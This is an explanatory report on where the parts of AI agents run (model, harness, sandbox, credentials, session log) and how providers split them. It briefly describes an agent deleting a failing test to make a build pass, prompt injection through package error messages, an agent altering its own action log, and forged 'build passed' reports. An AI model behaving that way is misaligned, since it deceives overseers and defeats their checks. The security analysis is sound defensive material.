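# Deployment architectures for AI agents: where they run and how their actions are logged and inspected

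## The parts of an AI agent and where each can run

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop and uses tools to carry out tasks with many steps. A chatbot stops after answering a question, but an agent given a bug report can open the files, run the tests, change the code and rerun the tests until they pass. Companies now leave agents to do such work unattended, on private code and inside internal systems, so it matters in practice where an agent runs, who can stop it, and who can find out afterwards what it did.

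A provider and an organisation share the work of running an AI agent. The provider serves the model over a network. It may be the model's developer, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, or a cloud company, such as Amazon, that offers other firms' models. The organisation is whoever puts the agent to work. The two can divide the agent's parts between them in more than one way, so an agent usually runs in several places at once.

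### The five parts

The model takes in text and images and produces text. Its context is everything it receives in one call. A model cannot open a file or run a command on its own. When Anthropic first offered its Claude models to developers in 2023, a developer sent a prompt, got back a completion and had to build everything else, according to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026).

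Most of that "everything else" is the harness, the program that calls the model, passes on its requests for action and returns the results to it. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) defines the term more broadly, as all code and configuration outside the model ("Agent = Model + Harness"). That definition is too broad for questions of placement because it combines the program that calls the model with the machine that executes the agent's commands, and these may belong to different companies. According to *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), the harness in the narrower sense determines which tools are available, what permissions each one gets, where execution happens, how to clean up or shorten the results, and when a risky action needs a person's approval.

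The sandbox is the isolated environment in which the agent's commands and code run, usually a container or a virtual machine with its own file system and shell. Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that let the agent into other systems. The session log is the append-only record of all events in one run, and it is stored outside the model's context. The context has a maximum size, and when it fills up during a long run, the harness replaces older material with a summary, so the model loses detail that is still in the log. *Scaling Managed Agents*, an Anthropic engineering post of April 2026, describes a design that also uses the log for recovery. If the harness crashes, a new one reads the log and continues from the last event.

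These are roles, and real products do not always give each one its own program. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) maps five coding harnesses onto a common scheme and finds that one, OpenCode, has no runtime sandbox, only permission checks inside the agent's own logic. Anthropic's engineers first put the log, harness and sandbox in a single container. If the container failed, the session was lost. Engineers could find out why a container had hung only by opening a shell inside it, but it often also held customer data, so the team effectively could not debug it.

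### One pass through the loop

Suppose the build for a company's main product fails overnight, and the company asks an agent to fix it. A build is the automatic process that compiles the source code, fetches the libraries it depends on and runs the tests. The agent needs access to the private repository that holds the code, and permission to push a change back to it. It also needs a shell to run the build in and a package registry, which is the server the build downloads its libraries from. The job is realistic, since Anthropic's *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (2026) lists fixing broken builds first among the critical tasks that agents are taking on.

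*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and other agents follow much the same pattern. The harness first assembles the context, consisting of standing instructions, a list of tools with the format for calling each, a description of the working directory and what the sandbox permits, and finally the request, and sends it to the model. The model writes some reasoning, perhaps that it should first find out which step of the build fails, and then a tool call, which is a structured request for an action. Here the call consists of the name of the shell tool and the build command.

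The tool call does nothing in the company's systems until the harness has checked it against its permission rules and handed it to the sandbox. The sandbox runs the build and returns the output, a few hundred lines that end in an error. The harness records the call and the output, adds both to the context and calls the model again. The model may then ask to read the file where the error occurred. Anthropic's guide to Claude Code, its coding agent, gives a typical sequence for failing tests: run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. The loop ends when the model writes a message that contains no tool call.

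In Codex, as Bolin describes it, the provider's server keeps no memory of the conversation between calls, so the harness sends the whole history every time. If each pass adds *k* tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write, the *n*th request carries about *nk* tokens, and a run of *N* passes sends roughly *kN*²/2. A hundred passes at 2,000 tokens each send about ten million tokens, of which only 200,000 are distinct. Bolin acknowledges this quadratic growth. With caching, processing the repeated part takes little computation. Because the requests don't depend on stored state, they suit customers with zero data retention, an agreement under which the provider does not store the content of model requests. At the company with the broken build, the harness therefore sends the contents of any file the agent reads to wherever the model is, and sends them again with each later call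 until it trims them from the history.

The shell is enough for building and for git, the program that manages versions of the code. To reach other systems, such as the ticket tracker in which a colleague reported the failure, an agent can use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface to tools and data. An MCP server for the ticket tracker publishes a list of the operations it offers, each with a name, a description and a format for its arguments. The harness adds these to the tools in the context, and when the model calls one, the MCP server carries it out. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool, and that MCP servers have to enforce their own guardrails. Even a strict sandbox therefore doesn't limit what the agent can do in the ticket tracker.

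### Four arrangements

With five parts and two parties there are 32 conceivable divisions. Four cover most of what organisations actually choose between.

| Arrangement | Model | Harness | Sandbox | Credentials | Session log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider runs everything | Provider | Provider | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Provider runs the harness, organisation runs the sandbox | Provider | Provider | Organisation | Both | Provider |
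| Organisation runs everything except the model | Provider | Organisation | Organisation | Organisation | Organisation |
| Organisation runs the model too | Organisation | Organisation | Organisation | Organisation | Organisation |

When the provider runs everything, the company supplies a task, a configuration and access to its repository. The provider clones the code into a sandbox on its own servers and runs the build there.

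If the company runs only the sandbox, the build runs on the company's machines while the loop stays with the provider. Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* describes how this works in its own service. The company runs a small program, called a worker, that fetches work from the provider's queue, executes each tool call locally and posts the result back. The worker needs only outbound connections, so the company does not have to open its network to incoming ones. The provider's vault can hold the credentials for MCP tools, and the company supplies any that the commands in its sandbox need.

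An organisation that runs everything except the model also runs the harness and keeps the log. Until recently, this meant building the platform or assembling it from parts. On 12 November 2026, Anthropic began to offer its whole agent service for customers to run this way, as a private beta. KIberblick's *Claude Managed Agents jetzt im eigenen Netz* (2026) compares it with the two older options, in which the service and the session history stay with Anthropic. The model remains remote, and Vonk's *Self-hosted Managed Agents* (2026) stresses that every prompt and every tool result still goes to a provider. Vonk worked from the documentation and has not run the beta.

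To run the model too, an organisation needs an open-weight model, whose developer has published its parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run it. The harness seldom prevents this. Codex, for example, can send its requests to any server that implements the same interface, so InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes it as model-agnostic.

Running an agent on an employee's laptop is a loose form of the arrangement in which the organisation runs everything except the model. The harness is a program on the laptop. Claude Code, for example, runs locally and sends all prompts and model outputs over the network to reach the model, according to Anthropic's data policies for the product. The log is a plain text file in the employee's home directory. The agent uses the employee's credentials and permissions, and according to Anthropic's guide it can run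 any command the employee could, subject to the approval settings. Four of the five parts are therefore on the organisation's side, but they may be held only by the employee. If nobody collects the log files, the security team has no record of the repair to the build. A program with the employee's full rights could also, in principle, alter the file that records its own actions. A company that counts its laptops as "self-hosted" therefore has the arrangement in the third row of the table, but without most of its benefits.

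### Control, capability and security

Arguments about these arrangements tend to slide between three different goods.

Control over an agent depends on who sets its rules and who holds the record of what it does. The rules cover which tools the agent has, when it must ask a person, and which network destinations it may reach. The permitted destinations form an allowlist, and all others are blocked. *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports Anthropic's suggestion that the allowlist for an agent that fixes builds might contain just the git host and the package registry. One party can set the rules while another holds the record. For example, a company that runs only the sandbox enforces the allowlist in its own firewall, but the authoritative log of the session is on the provider's servers.

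Capability means what the agent can do, and at what cost. What it can do depends on the quality of the model and on the environment the agent runs in. Even with a strong model, an agent that cannot reach the company's internal package registry will not repair a build that depends on it. The costs include the provider's fees, the hardware and the working time of the people who maintain the system. Anthropic's *Run Claude Code sessions on your own compute* recommends the hosted service to most enterprises and tells the rest to plan for engineers who will own the setup and maintenance. Anthropic has a commercial interest in recommending the hosted service, but hardly any in the advice about engineers.

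Security depends on which failures stay in the part where they began. In Anthropic's early single-container design, the code that the model generated ran in the same place as the credentials, so an attacker only had to get the model to read its own environment. With the tokens, the attacker could start new sessions without restrictions. Anthropic fixed this by putting the tokens out of the sandbox's reach. When the model calls an MCP tool, a proxy outside the sandbox fetches the credential from a vault and makes the call, so neither the sandbox nor the harness ever has it. OpenAI similarly advises in its developer documentation that running the harness inside the sandbox is convenient for prototypes but puts control of the agent and execution of its commands within one boundary.

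Whoever runs the parts can get this protection by separating them. An agent that pushes code through a proxy cannot leak the token, but it can still push a bad change.

### Four sources of trouble

Prompt injection occurs when an agent reads material containing text that the model takes as an instruction and that diverts it from its task. In the build example, a library's documentation, a code comment, or an error message printed by a malicious package during installation could contain an instruction to upload the configuration files to some address. The attack is possible because instructions and material reach the model in the same context. Labels in the context mark where each item came from and how much weight it deserves, but they only influence what the model does next and don't block actions the way a firewall rule does.

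The agent can also go wrong without an attacker. It may misread the error and break something else, or it may take a misaligned action, one that serves a goal other than its user's, such as deleting the failing test so that the build passes. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for heads of security, calls an agent that drifts from its user's intent "indistinguishable from an insider attack". The comparison fits in at least one respect, since the agent is already inside the system with valid credentials.

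A breach or misuse at the provider would expose or corrupt whatever data the provider holds. In Anthropic's hosted agent service, that includes full transcripts, which are kept until the customer deletes them. If an organisation keeps its own log instead, only the model requests and whatever the provider retains of them are exposed. For commercial users of Claude Code, the provider retains 30 days' worth by default.

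The organisation can also misconfigure the parts it runs, and the risk grows with each part it takes over. Anthropic's *Security model*, which divides the duties for sandboxes that customers run, warns that without limits on outbound traffic a compromised tool can reach any host on the internet. It also says that Anthropic does not inspect the customer's sandbox image and cannot know when a customer's key has leaked. In the build example, the mistake could be as simple as giving the agent a token that can push to every repository in the company when it needs only one.

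## The case for letting the provider run the agent

During 2026, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Amazon all began offering services that take a task and a configuration and run the whole agent loop on the provider's machines. One selling point is that a company that doesn't run its own harness or sandbox can't misconfigure one. Anthropic and OpenAI, which also train the models, further argue that a harness has to change when the model changes, and that customers are better off leaving that work to them.

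### Why a harness goes stale

Developers build guesses about a model's weaknesses into its harness. For example, Anthropic's engineers report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks early as its context filled, even with room left, a behavior that came to be known as "context anxiety". To counter it, they added context resets, in which the harness clears the context and lets the model start again from a short handover. When they ran the same harness with Claude Opus 4.5, released about two months later, the behavior was gone and the resets only added overhead.

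The new model didn't need the resets, but nothing in the account suggests that they made it fail. The case therefore doesn't support Anthropic's later, stronger conclusion that an agent "breaks down" when its harness doesn't keep up with the model. The engineers' account of where their agent's commands ran is a better example. They first gave each agent a single environment because earlier models could not keep track of several and decide where to send each piece of work. Later models could, and the single environment then limited them. So an outdated harness can waste time on a weakness that no longer exists, and it can also keep the model from using an ability it has gained.

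OpenAI made the same argument when it launched its Agents API, a hosted version of the Codex harness, on 10 September 2026. According to *Introducing the Agents API* (2026), developers often have to rework a harness before they can benefit from a new model. The hosted harness summarises old context automatically and loads a tool's definition only when the agent needs it. It also lets the model write code that chains tool calls and filters their results, so only the relevant part enters the context. A company with its own harness would have to build these features itself or wait for someone else to build them.

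AWS claims in its launch notice, *AgentCore harness in now generally available* (2026), that the harness shapes an agent's performance as much as the model does. OpenAI quotes a customer, Ciridae, whose score on its own evaluation rose from 0.71 to 0.85 after it moved to the Agents API. That is a large gain, but OpenAI chose the quotation, which describes neither the tasks nor Ciridae's previous harness. The result is decent evidence that a harness can matter a lot, but other companies can't reliably predict their own gains from it.

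The argument shows that somebody should keep the harness up to date, but a company can do that without handing over the loop. Anthropic offers the Claude Agent SDK, a library that contains the Claude Code harness and that customers run on their own servers. The Codex harness is open source. A company can update either one by installing a new version of a package. Having the provider host the agent saves the company that step and the work of keeping the surrounding infrastructure running, but it also lets the provider change the harness under an agent that was working well. OpenAI's promise of versioned access to new harness features addresses this risk, perhaps intentionally. For a new model, Anthropic advises companies to switch the agent over and rerun their own tests, which is sensible whoever runs the harness.

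### Anthropic's design of April 2026

The case for letting the provider host the machinery around the model rests on how easily that machinery fails. Anthropic's engineers report that they first put the session log, the harness and the sandbox in a single container. This let the harness edit files directly and meant nobody had to design connections between services. But the container became what system administrators call a pet, a machine that someone has to keep running because nobody can replace it. When a session hung, the engineers could see only its stream of events, in which a bug in the harness, a lost network packet and a failed container all looked alike.

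Anthropic also built the harness on the assumption that everything the agent worked on would be in the container with it. To let the agent reach systems in their private cloud network, customers had to connect that network to Anthropic's or run the harness themselves.

The April design separates the three parts and lets them communicate through a handful of operations:

| Operation | What it does |
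|---|---|
| `execute(name, input)` | Sends a tool call to a sandbox or another tool and returns the result as text |
| `provision({resources})` | Starts a new sandbox from a standard recipe |
| `emitEvent(id, event)` | Adds an event to the session log |
| `wake(sessionId)` | Starts a new harness for an existing session |
| `getSession(id)` | Fetches the session's log of events |

Suppose the machine running the build-repair agent's sandbox fails forty minutes into the job. The harness, which runs elsewhere, receives an error from `execute` and passes it to the model as it would a failed test. If the model tries again, the harness can call `provision` for a fresh sandbox and continue. If the harness crashes instead, the service calls `wake` with the session's identifier, and the new harness calls `getSession`, rebuilds the context from the log and continues from the last event. It needs nothing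 from the old harness's memory, because the old harness had been writing each event to the log with `emitEvent`.

This protects the history of the run better than it protects the work, because the log records what the agent did but doesn't copy the disk. If the agent had edited six files and pushed none of them, a fresh sandbox built from the recipe would contain the original versions. Anthropic saves a container's state when its session goes idle, which helps with pauses but not necessarily with a machine that fails mid-command. The model can usually find its earlier edits in the log and make them again.

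The engineers don't discuss a harder case, in which a harness crashes after sending a command but before recording the result. The log then contains a request with no result, so the replacement harness has no way to determine from it whether the command ran. Running the tests twice does no harm, but publishing a release twice might, so a company using this design or a similar one should want such commands to be safe to repeat.

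Anthropic's engineers compare their operations to those of an operating system. A program can call `read()` the same way whether the data is on a 1970s disk pack or a modern solid-state drive, and their harness can likewise call `execute` the same way regardless of what handles the call. They want the operations to outlast the current harness, which they argue will become outdated.

### The gain in speed

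Anthropic found that the separation shortened the time to first token, which is the wait between a session accepting work and the model producing the first piece of its response. In the old design, every session waited for a container to start, clone the repository and fetch pending events, even if the user had only asked a question. In the new one, the model can start as soon as the service has read those events from the log. The median wait fell by roughly 60%, and the 95th-percentile wait, which only the slowest 5% of sessions exceed, fell by over 90%.

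Those figures compare Anthropic's service with its own earlier version. They don't show that it is faster than a harness a company runs on its own server, where there may be no container to wait for. Anthropic published the percentages without the underlying times, so outsiders can't tell how much time the median user saved.

They also measure a delay that matters little for a job like the broken build. The agent needs a sandbox for its first command, so it still needs the container, although Anthropic now starts the container while the model is still reasoning. If starting it takes 30 seconds and the repair takes 40 minutes, removing the whole delay would save about 1% of the total time, at an hour when nobody is watching. The improvement matters much more for an assistant that someone is talking to. It doesn't show either kind of user whether the agent's answer is right.

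### Credentials that the agent can use but not read

Anthropic's engineers preferred to keep credentials where generated code could not reach them. Issuing credentials with limited permissions also reduces the damage if one is stolen, but the engineers thought this insufficient by itself, because it depends on a guess about what a model cannot do with those permissions, and models keep improving.

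For a code repository, the company supplies an access token when it creates the session. The service uses the token to clone the repository while setting up the sandbox, then adds it to git's settings for the remote copy so that the agent can pull and push without handling it. Taken literally, this would let any program in the sandbox read the token, because git normally keeps the remote copy's address, along with any token included in it, in a plain text file. The developer reference *Managed Agents* describes a safer arrangement in which the token never enters the container. Git traffic passes through a proxy on Anthropic's side, which adds the token after the request has left the sandbox. Anthropic describes the same arrangement for Claude Code sessions that it hosts in its cloud.

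The choice of token still matters because the proxy adds it to whatever the agent sends to the attached repository's host. Anthropic's *Accessing GitHub* lists `repo` as the scope required to clone a private repository. On GitHub, a classic token with that scope covers every private repository its owner can reach. A company can instead limit a fine-grained GitHub token to reading and writing the contents of one repository, which is all the build agent needs to clone and push. To open a pull request, a proposal for colleagues to review the change, the agent also needs GitHub's MCP server.

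Other credentials go into the encrypted vault. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* distinguishes tokens for MCP servers from secrets that programs read from environment variables, which are named values the operating system gives them. The service stores each MCP token under its server's address and adds the token when the agent connects to that server. It also checks the vault periodically during a run, so when a company revokes a credential, the change takes effect without stopping the agent.

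The real keys for environment variables stay outside the sandbox. Suppose the build downloads libraries from a package registry that requires a key. The sandbox has a variable with the expected name, but it holds only a placeholder. The build sends the placeholder in its request to the registry, and a proxy at the edge of the network swaps in the real key if the registry is on that credential's list of permitted hosts. A malicious package that sends the variable to an attacker reveals only the placeholder. Anthropic recommends making the swap only in the request header, where most services expect a key. Agents often assemble the request body from material they are working with, so an attacker could plant the placeholder in that material and get the real key posted in, say, a public comment on a permitted site.

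Some programs don't work with placeholder keys. A program that checks its key's format at startup may reject the placeholder, and one that uses the key to calculate a signature, as requests to Amazon's cloud require, will calculate the wrong signature. Temporary tokens can also leak. When a program exchanges its key for a temporary token, the proxy replaces the placeholder in the outgoing request but doesn't hide the token in the response, so the token reaches the sandbox in readable form. Anthropic tells customers to make such exchanges themselves and store the resulting token in the vault.

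OpenAI uses the same placeholder method in the sandboxes it hosts, and Google adds credentials to outgoing requests through a proxy. The technique is therefore a reason to choose any of these providers over a homemade agent with its keys in a configuration file, at least until the company builds its own proxy, but it no longer sets one provider apart from another.

### Keeping the sandbox at home

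The company with the broken build keeps its package registry and test database on an internal network, which a sandbox hosted by Anthropic cannot reach. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* explains that in May 2026 the company began to let customers supply the sandbox while Anthropic kept the harness. The April design had made this fairly easy, because the harness already called its sandbox through `execute`, which worked the same way regardless of whose machine the sandbox ran on.

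When the build fails, the company's systems create a session through Anthropic's API and direct it to the company's own environment. The session waits in Anthropic's queue until the company's worker claims it. Anthropic's service rejects any request to attach a GitHub repository to a self-hosted sandbox, so the company puts the code in place itself, using a script that checks the repository out into the worker's directory.

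The model, running on Anthropic's side, then writes a tool call that contains the build command. The worker collects the call over an outbound connection and runs the command with the permissions of its own process. The build fetches libraries from the internal registry without leaving the company's network, compiles most of the program and stops at an error. The worker sends the output to Anthropic, where the harness records it and adds it to the model's context. The libraries, the partly built program and any unopened files stay on the company's network, but Anthropic now has the error message and will also receive the text of the next file the model reads.

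OpenAI offers the same division in its Agents API. OpenAI's *Architecture* describes three settings for the environment. With `none`, the agent has no machine on which to run commands, but it can still call remote MCP servers and functions in the customer's application. That would be enough to sort failure reports in the ticket tracker. With `openai_hosted`, OpenAI supplies the sandbox. The largest size OpenAI lists has four processors and 16 GB of memory, which is modest for compiling a big product. Outbound network access is on unless the customer restricts it.

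The third setting, `self_hosted`, can use anything from a laptop to a rented container. The company runs `codex exec-server` there, which opens an outbound connection to OpenAI and keeps it open. Commands arrive and results return over that connection, so the build command takes much the same route as with Anthropic's worker, and the company's application doesn't have to forward each command. In May 2026 VentureBeat could still describe the separation between a hosted loop and the customer's own tool execution as a difference between Anthropic and OpenAI, but that difference was gone by September.

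MCP tools need a separate arrangement because the provider's harness calls them directly rather than through the sandbox. If the ticket tracker's MCP server is on the company's internal network, the call cannot reach it. Anthropic's *MCP tunnels* describes a solution in which the company runs two programs inside its network. One opens an outbound connection to Cloudflare, a network company that carries the traffic. The other decrypts each request and passes it to the right MCP server. Only the company holds the private key for this inner layer of encryption, so Cloudflare cannot read the requests or responses. Cloudflare does learn the machine's address, the timing of connections and the volume of data.

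A tunnel and a self-hosted sandbox are independent. A company could leave the build in Anthropic's sandbox and use a tunnel only for the ticket tracker, or run the build in its own sandbox and call a public MCP server. It can also avoid the tunnel by having its own worker offer the ticket tracker's operations as tools. Using the worker may be safer for an important system, because Anthropic still labels tunnels a research preview, doesn't guarantee uptime and reserves the right to discontinue them. OpenAI's equivalent of the tunnel also relies on an outbound connection.

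When Anthropic announced these features in May, The Decoder's *Anthropic adds self-hosted sandboxes and MCP tunnels to Claude Managed Agents* pointed out that the company was keeping control of the agent itself. That is still true of the split form, but since November customers have been able to request the version in which they run everything except the model.

### What Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer

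The large cloud companies sell hosted agents too, but most of their services divide the work differently.

| Service | Who runs the loop | Where shell commands run |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Managed Agents | Anthropic | Anthropic's sandbox or the organisation's |
| OpenAI, Agents API | OpenAI | OpenAI's sandbox or the organisation's |
| Amazon, AgentCore harness | Amazon | A small virtual machine at Amazon |
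| Google, managed agents | Google | Google's sandbox |
| Microsoft, hosted agents | Microsoft, often with the customer's own harness | Microsoft's sandbox |

Amazon comes closest to the split. Its harness became generally available in June 2026 and gives each session its own small virtual machine with a shell. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore harness is now generally available* describes `inline_function` tools. When the model calls one, the harness sends the request to the customer's application and waits for an answer. The company could define a function that runs the build on its own machines and returns the output. The agent's general-purpose shell would still run at Amazon, though. Somebody would also have to write a function for everything else the agent might need to do internally.

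Amazon also has a joint product with OpenAI, in preview since April, that runs the Codex harness in Amazon's cloud. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents, powered by OpenAI (Preview)* says that the agent and the model both run inside AWS, with Amazon's service as the default place for computation. The launch notice, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers OpenAI models, Codex, and Managed Agents (Limited Preview)* (2026), is less clear. It says that each agent "runs in your environment", which a reader might take to mean the customer's own machines. The difference may matter little to a company whose code and build servers are already at Amazon, but it does matter to one with its own data centre.

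Google introduced managed agents in May 2026. *Introducing Managed Agents in the Gemini API* (Çevik and Schmid, 2026) presents them as agents that a developer can start in a temporary sandbox with a single call. Google offers them on two platforms with opposite defaults for network access. In the Gemini API, the sandbox can reach the whole internet until the customer sets an allowlist. On Google's enterprise platform, the sandbox can reach nothing until the customer sets one, according to Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform sandbox environment*. A team that tested its agent in the Gemini API and moved it to the enterprise platform could see errors when requests were blocked, while a team moving the other way could give its agent open internet access without seeing any error.

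Microsoft nearly reverses the split with its hosted agents, which entered public preview in April. Customers bring agent code written with almost any framework, and Microsoft runs it in an isolated sandbox for each session. The customer therefore decides how the loop works but doesn't operate the machine it runs on. For customers who don't want to write a harness, Microsoft provides one and operates both the loop and the sandbox. Customers can attach agents to a virtual network they control, but they are responsible for sizing it and planning its addresses, according to Microsoft's *Deep dive into Foundry Agent Service networking*.

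A customer of Amazon or Google can still get the split by buying Anthropic's service through either cloud. On Google's cloud, the customer has to write their own worker because the ready-made ones don't work there.

Hosting fees are small. AWS doesn't charge separately for its harness and, at the June launch, charged $0.0895 per processor-hour and $0.00945 per gigabyte-hour of memory. At those rates, an hour of continuous work on two processors with 4 GB of memory would cost about 22 cents. OpenAI charges nothing for the Agents API beyond the tokens and tools an agent uses, and Google isn't billing for the sandbox during its preview. Model usage will usually cost far more than hosting. Google estimates that a single interaction uses between 100,000 and 3 million tokens.

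### Dependence on one provider

A provider's hosting may be cheap, but moving an agent off it can take a lot of work. Schmalbach, a software developer, argues in *Google's Managed Agents Put Your Runtime in Google's Cloud* that Google's service does more than provide access to a model. Depending on the configuration, Google can also hold the agent's runtime, files, network policy and stored interactions. A company that has left all of these with Google must rebuild or move each one to leave, whereas a company that only calls a model can switch to another by changing its harness.

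Providers have partly addressed lock-in. AWS lets customers use models from several companies and switch between them mid-session without losing the conversation. One command exports a configured agent as code that the customer can run on AWS or elsewhere. This reduces dependence on the model's developer, but the customer still depends a good deal on AWS, since the exported agent uses Amazon's memory and identity services until someone replaces them. OpenAI's harness is open source, so a customer can read how the agent loop works and could run it independently, but the code doesn't include the hosted sessions or the vault.

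The design is easy to copy. Microsoft's developer site shows how to rebuild Anthropic's separation of harness, sandbox and log on Microsoft's hosted agents, including the single `execute` operation that every tool call passes through. A company that understands how its hosted agent works could do the same.

AWS's promise that customers can move freely between models conflicts with the argument about stale harnesses. If a harness needs tuning to each model's behaviour, then one harness that serves every model must be a compromise. Anthropic claims that summarising context, running tools and caching work differently on Claude than on other models, while AWS describes switching models as seamless. Both companies have a commercial interest in their claims, but a customer can test them on its own work fairly cheaply by giving twenty old build failures to both services and counting the repairs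 that pass.

Depending on a provider also carries the risk that the service will change. Anthropic's managed agents and OpenAI's Agents API are both in beta. Anthropic's hosted service is stateful, which lets a run survive a crash but also disqualifies the service from zero data retention. Customers required by contract or law to have zero data retention cannot use the service in this form.

### The work that the split leaves behind

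A company that moves the sandbox into its own network must also maintain it. Some of that work is routine for anyone who runs build servers, such as removing unneeded privileges, limiting which directories a process can see and storing keys properly. Other tasks arise because the system is split between the provider and the company, and these are easier to overlook.

The worker identifies itself to the provider with a key, which the code that the agent runs may be able to access. OpenAI says that agent-generated code can read its environment key, so it has limited the key to connecting environments. Anthropic's key lets its holder collect work from the environment's queue and submit results. In principle, someone who stole it could take work intended for another session, or send the model a false report that the build had passed. Anthropic recommends separate workspaces and environments for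 users or code that should not trust one another. The split puts a credential near untrusted code again, which is a weaker form of the problem that the April design had solved.

The placeholder method doesn't extend to self-hosted sandboxes either. A company that wants it there has to run its own proxy or rent a sandbox from a firm such as Vercel that adds credentials at the network's edge. Otherwise, the key for the package registry will probably end up in the sandbox in plain text.

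Anthropic also lets agents keep notes between sessions in what it calls memory stores, which it hosts. The worker downloads a copy for each session. A customer can mark a store as read-only, which stops changes from reaching the original. The agent's shell can still alter the local copy, though, and later steps in the same session may read the altered version. A prompt injection could therefore change guidance that the customer believed was fixed. Anthropic's remedy is to remove the shell and any custom tool that can write files, but an agent without a shell cannot run a build.

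With OpenAI's service, the customer's application has to start the sandbox, reconnect it when the connection drops, and shut it down. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox lifecycle*, if the connection drops during a build, the command may die and nothing restarts it. The agent's turn may still finish normally, so the company has to check the results of individual tools. A replacement machine doesn't contain the old one's files unless the company saved them. When new input needs a sandbox, OpenAI waits up to five minutes for one to connect before the request fails.

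Even shutting down the sandbox takes some care. An event marking the session as idle can arrive just before waiting input starts a new turn, so a program that shuts the machine down on that event may kill the next job. Deleting the session does not stop the machine, so the company keeps paying for it.

Both providers let customers outsource this work to specialist firms, including Modal, Daytona and Cloudflare, which rent out sandboxes by the session. Anthropic classes these sandboxes as self-hosted in its announcement, but a company that uses one has its private repository on one supplier's servers and the model and agent loop with another.

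## The case for running everything except the model

A company that runs only the sandbox still depends on the provider for the agent loop and the authoritative log. If it also runs the harness, every tool call passes through a program it controls before anything executes, so the company decides which actions need approval and which are forbidden. It also holds the credentials and the record of each run, and it chooses who serves the model.

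Self-hosting also works for customers who can't use Anthropic's hosted service because they need zero data retention. The transcripts stay in the customer's database, and a customer's existing zero-data-retention agreement with Anthropic covers the model requests. Vonk concludes that self-hosting is the way for a company to extend such an agreement to agents.

The harness can run on a shared server or on each employee's computer. On a server, the company's main job is to keep the service secure and running. On employees' computers, it also has to stop people from switching off the safeguards.

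### Anthropic's service on the company's servers

Customers can join the private beta of self-hosted Claude Managed Agents only through an Anthropic account team. According to KIberblick, which draws on the documentation, an installation consists of a server program called `cma-server` that handles the agent sessions, a PostgreSQL database (version 16 or later) that stores them, and workers that run the agent's shell and file tools. Anthropic supplies the configuration for starting all three with Docker or on Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines. Employees can log in through the company's identity provider, and the company can keep keys in its secrets manager. Anthropic has no remote access to the server or its logs.

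The overnight repair runs much as it does when the company hosts only the sandbox, but the session starts on the company's server and the output goes into the company's database. The error message still goes to whoever serves the model.

The worker gives the agent a real shell with the worker's permissions. If an administrator starts the worker with full rights to the machine, the agent has them too, and only the container or virtual machine around the worker limits the damage the agent can do. Groups with different levels of trust need separate installations, so a company that wants to keep its contractors' agents apart from those working on its main product would run two servers and two databases.

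The self-hosted version lacks some of the hosted version's features, including scheduled runs and webhooks (messages a service sends to another program when something happens). The build agent doesn't need a schedule because a failed build starts it, but without webhooks the company's systems have to check whether the agent has finished. The self-hosted version also has more limited support for running several agents together. It blocks Git hosts, MCP servers and web tools until an administrator adds them to an allowlist, which is inconvenient at first but a good default for an agent that needs only a few destinations.

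Vonk says an existing agent doesn't need rewriting because the API is the same. That is true of the code that calls the API, but stored agents and sessions don't transfer, so the company has to recreate them on its own server.

### Choosing who serves the model

The server sends model requests to Anthropic by default. A company can instead send them through Amazon Bedrock, Google's cloud, Microsoft Foundry or its own gateway, a program that all its model requests pass through. Anthropic promises only a choice of where requests to Claude go, although KIberblick's comparison lists the model as coming from Anthropic "or a freely chosen provider", which might suggest that any model will work. The three cloud services let a company avoid buying directly from Anthropic, but it still uses Anthropic's model.

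That choice still has some value, because a company that already buys Claude through Amazon in a European region can keep its agents' model requests under the same contract and in the same region. But this doesn't protect the company if Claude becomes worse than a competitor's model or Anthropic raises its prices everywhere. According to Vonk, the organisation takes on the responsibility but remains dependent.

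The route also affects what happens when a safety classifier, a program that screens requests for dangerous content, declines one. If the company uses Anthropic's own API, the server by default sends the request to another Claude model. Anthropic picks that model, which may be less capable. Vonk found in the documentation that nothing reports the switch, so the company discovers it only by reading the session afterwards. The setting `inference.model_fallback: false` turns this behaviour off.

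Leaving the fallback on, as it is by default, is defensible for an overnight repair. If the failing tests contain sample attack code, a classifier might mistake it for a request to write malware. A weaker model may then still fix the build, whereas without the fallback the refusal would stand and someone might have to deal with it in the morning. But a company should turn the fallback off if it must know which model changed its code or is comparing models on its own build failures, because it could otherwise credit one model with another's work.

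### OpenAI's library for building the harness

OpenAI's Agents SDK is a library that developers put inside their own application, so the application runs the harness. OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (2026), which announced a major update in April, argues that managed services make agents easier to deploy but constrain where they run and how they reach sensitive data. Five months later, OpenAI began selling its own managed service, the Agents API, although customers can supply the sandbox.

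A developer can run the sandbox in Docker, on a hosted service such as Modal or Cloudflare, or in an environment of their own, and can switch between these by changing the run's configuration, without rewriting the agent. A manifest lists the files, repositories and storage that a new sandbox should start with.

The SDK can also save a snapshot of the workspace. If the sandbox fails, a new one can start from the last snapshot, so the model doesn't have to repeat the edits already in it. Snapshots don't include remote storage mounted in the sandbox.

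The harness saves its own state separately, including any pending approvals. If the agent reaches a command that needs a person's approval at three in the morning, the application can save the run, and the agent can continue in the same workspace once someone answers at nine.

A company has to build more with the library than with Anthropic's self-hosted server. Its developers must write the application that starts runs, stores their state and decides who may use them. The harness can keep its own credentials outside the sandbox, but the SDK passes values that the build needs, such as the package registry key, into the sandbox as environment variables. OpenAI recommends using the sandbox provider's secrets system where there is one. Companies that don't use one have weaker protection than the hosted services provide with placeholder keys. OpenAI announced the update as generally available,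 but its documentation still lists sandbox agents as beta, with defaults that may change.

### Codex on an employee's computer

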